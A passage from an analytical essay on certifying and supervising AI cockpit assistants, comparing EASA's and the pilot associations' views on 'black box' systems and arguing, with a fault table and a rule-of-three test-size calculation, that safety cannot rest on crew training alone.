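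Asking crews to name an option first still seems sensible for diversions, where pilots have time and the assistant may lack important facts. It also gives instructors a first answer to compare with the final one.

### The dispute over black boxes

ECA and IFALPA would settle much of this at certification by keeping untraceable "black box" systems out of aircraft. They also object to regulators promoting trust in AI as a goal in itself. They think trust should follow from transparency, thorough certification and training.

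EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to open the "AI black box" completely. It wants them to open it as far as practicable, test how the system performs on new data, and monitor its safety in service. They may then have to deal with the remaining risk by other means. EASA also says that engineers and accident investigators need a detailed account of how the system works, while pilots need information they can understand and use in the time available.

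The disagreement is over whether evidence of how a system behaves can replace an understanding of why. The associations have a good point that if nobody can find out why a network mistook a taxiway for a runway, it is hard to show that an update has fixed the fault. But traceability doesn't protect the crew during the flight. Engineers could trace every step of MCAS and the 777's autothrottle, and crews still misread both. A network that nobody can fully explain could be easier to supervise than either, if an independent source reliably showed when it was wrong and the crew had time to react. EASA's approach therefore seems more workable for systems that only give information, as long as manufacturers test whether crews catch the errors.

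Neither approach removes the need for training. A confidence display is useful only to pilots who know what the figure covers and what to do when it falls. A fully traceable system still has limits that pilots must learn. Gaube and colleagues doubt that oversight always works, but they include proper training in their definition of oversight. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to build better interfaces and also ask organisations to preserve people's skills.

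### Which faults training can address

The evidence suggests a rough division of work between trainers and designers.

| Fault | What training can do | What the design has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots don't know what data the system uses or where it performs poorly | Correct most of it | Supply accurate limits in terms pilots can observe |
| Pilots know a limit but forget to check | Help, through practice with unexpected errors | Put the independent source next to the output |
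| Pilots accept recommendations out of habit | Help somewhat | Show the facts first, and make rejecting as easy as accepting |
| Most alerts are false | Explain why, and delay the loss of trust | Reduce the false alerts |
| The system leaves its design domain and nothing in the cockpit shows it | Nothing | Add a monitor, or forbid use where this can happen |
| The output is wrong and the crew have no independent evidence | Nothing | Add a second source, or remove the function |
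| Trained crews need more time than they have | Shorten the response a little | Warn earlier, or make the system safe without the crew |

Pilots can't catch and correct an error if they have no evidence of it or too little time to respond. If a manufacturer's safety case depends on them doing so, more training will shift blame to the pilots without reducing the risk.

For the faults in between, the airline can use the override rate to decide. If the rate rises from 50% to 90% after a better course, the earlier course was the problem. If well-trained crews remain at 70% after several attempts, the manufacturer should change the display or the alert.

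The safety assessment may demand far more than 90%. In the earlier calculation, no more than one crew in 10,000 could respond wrongly. Showing this in a simulator is practically impossible. If every crew in a test responds correctly, the test supports, with 95% confidence, a failure share no higher than $r$ only if the number of crews is at least about:

$$N \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

To show that fewer than one crew in 10,000 fails, a test would need 30,000 crews without a single miss. Even 300 crews would be a very large simulator study, and a perfect result would show only that fewer than about 1% fail. A manufacturer therefore can't show by testing that training makes crews reliable enough, and should design the system so that safety doesn't depend on that training. Until the design changes, an airline can limit the system to conditions in which crews have an independent source of information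 and enough time to use it, or leave the system switched off.
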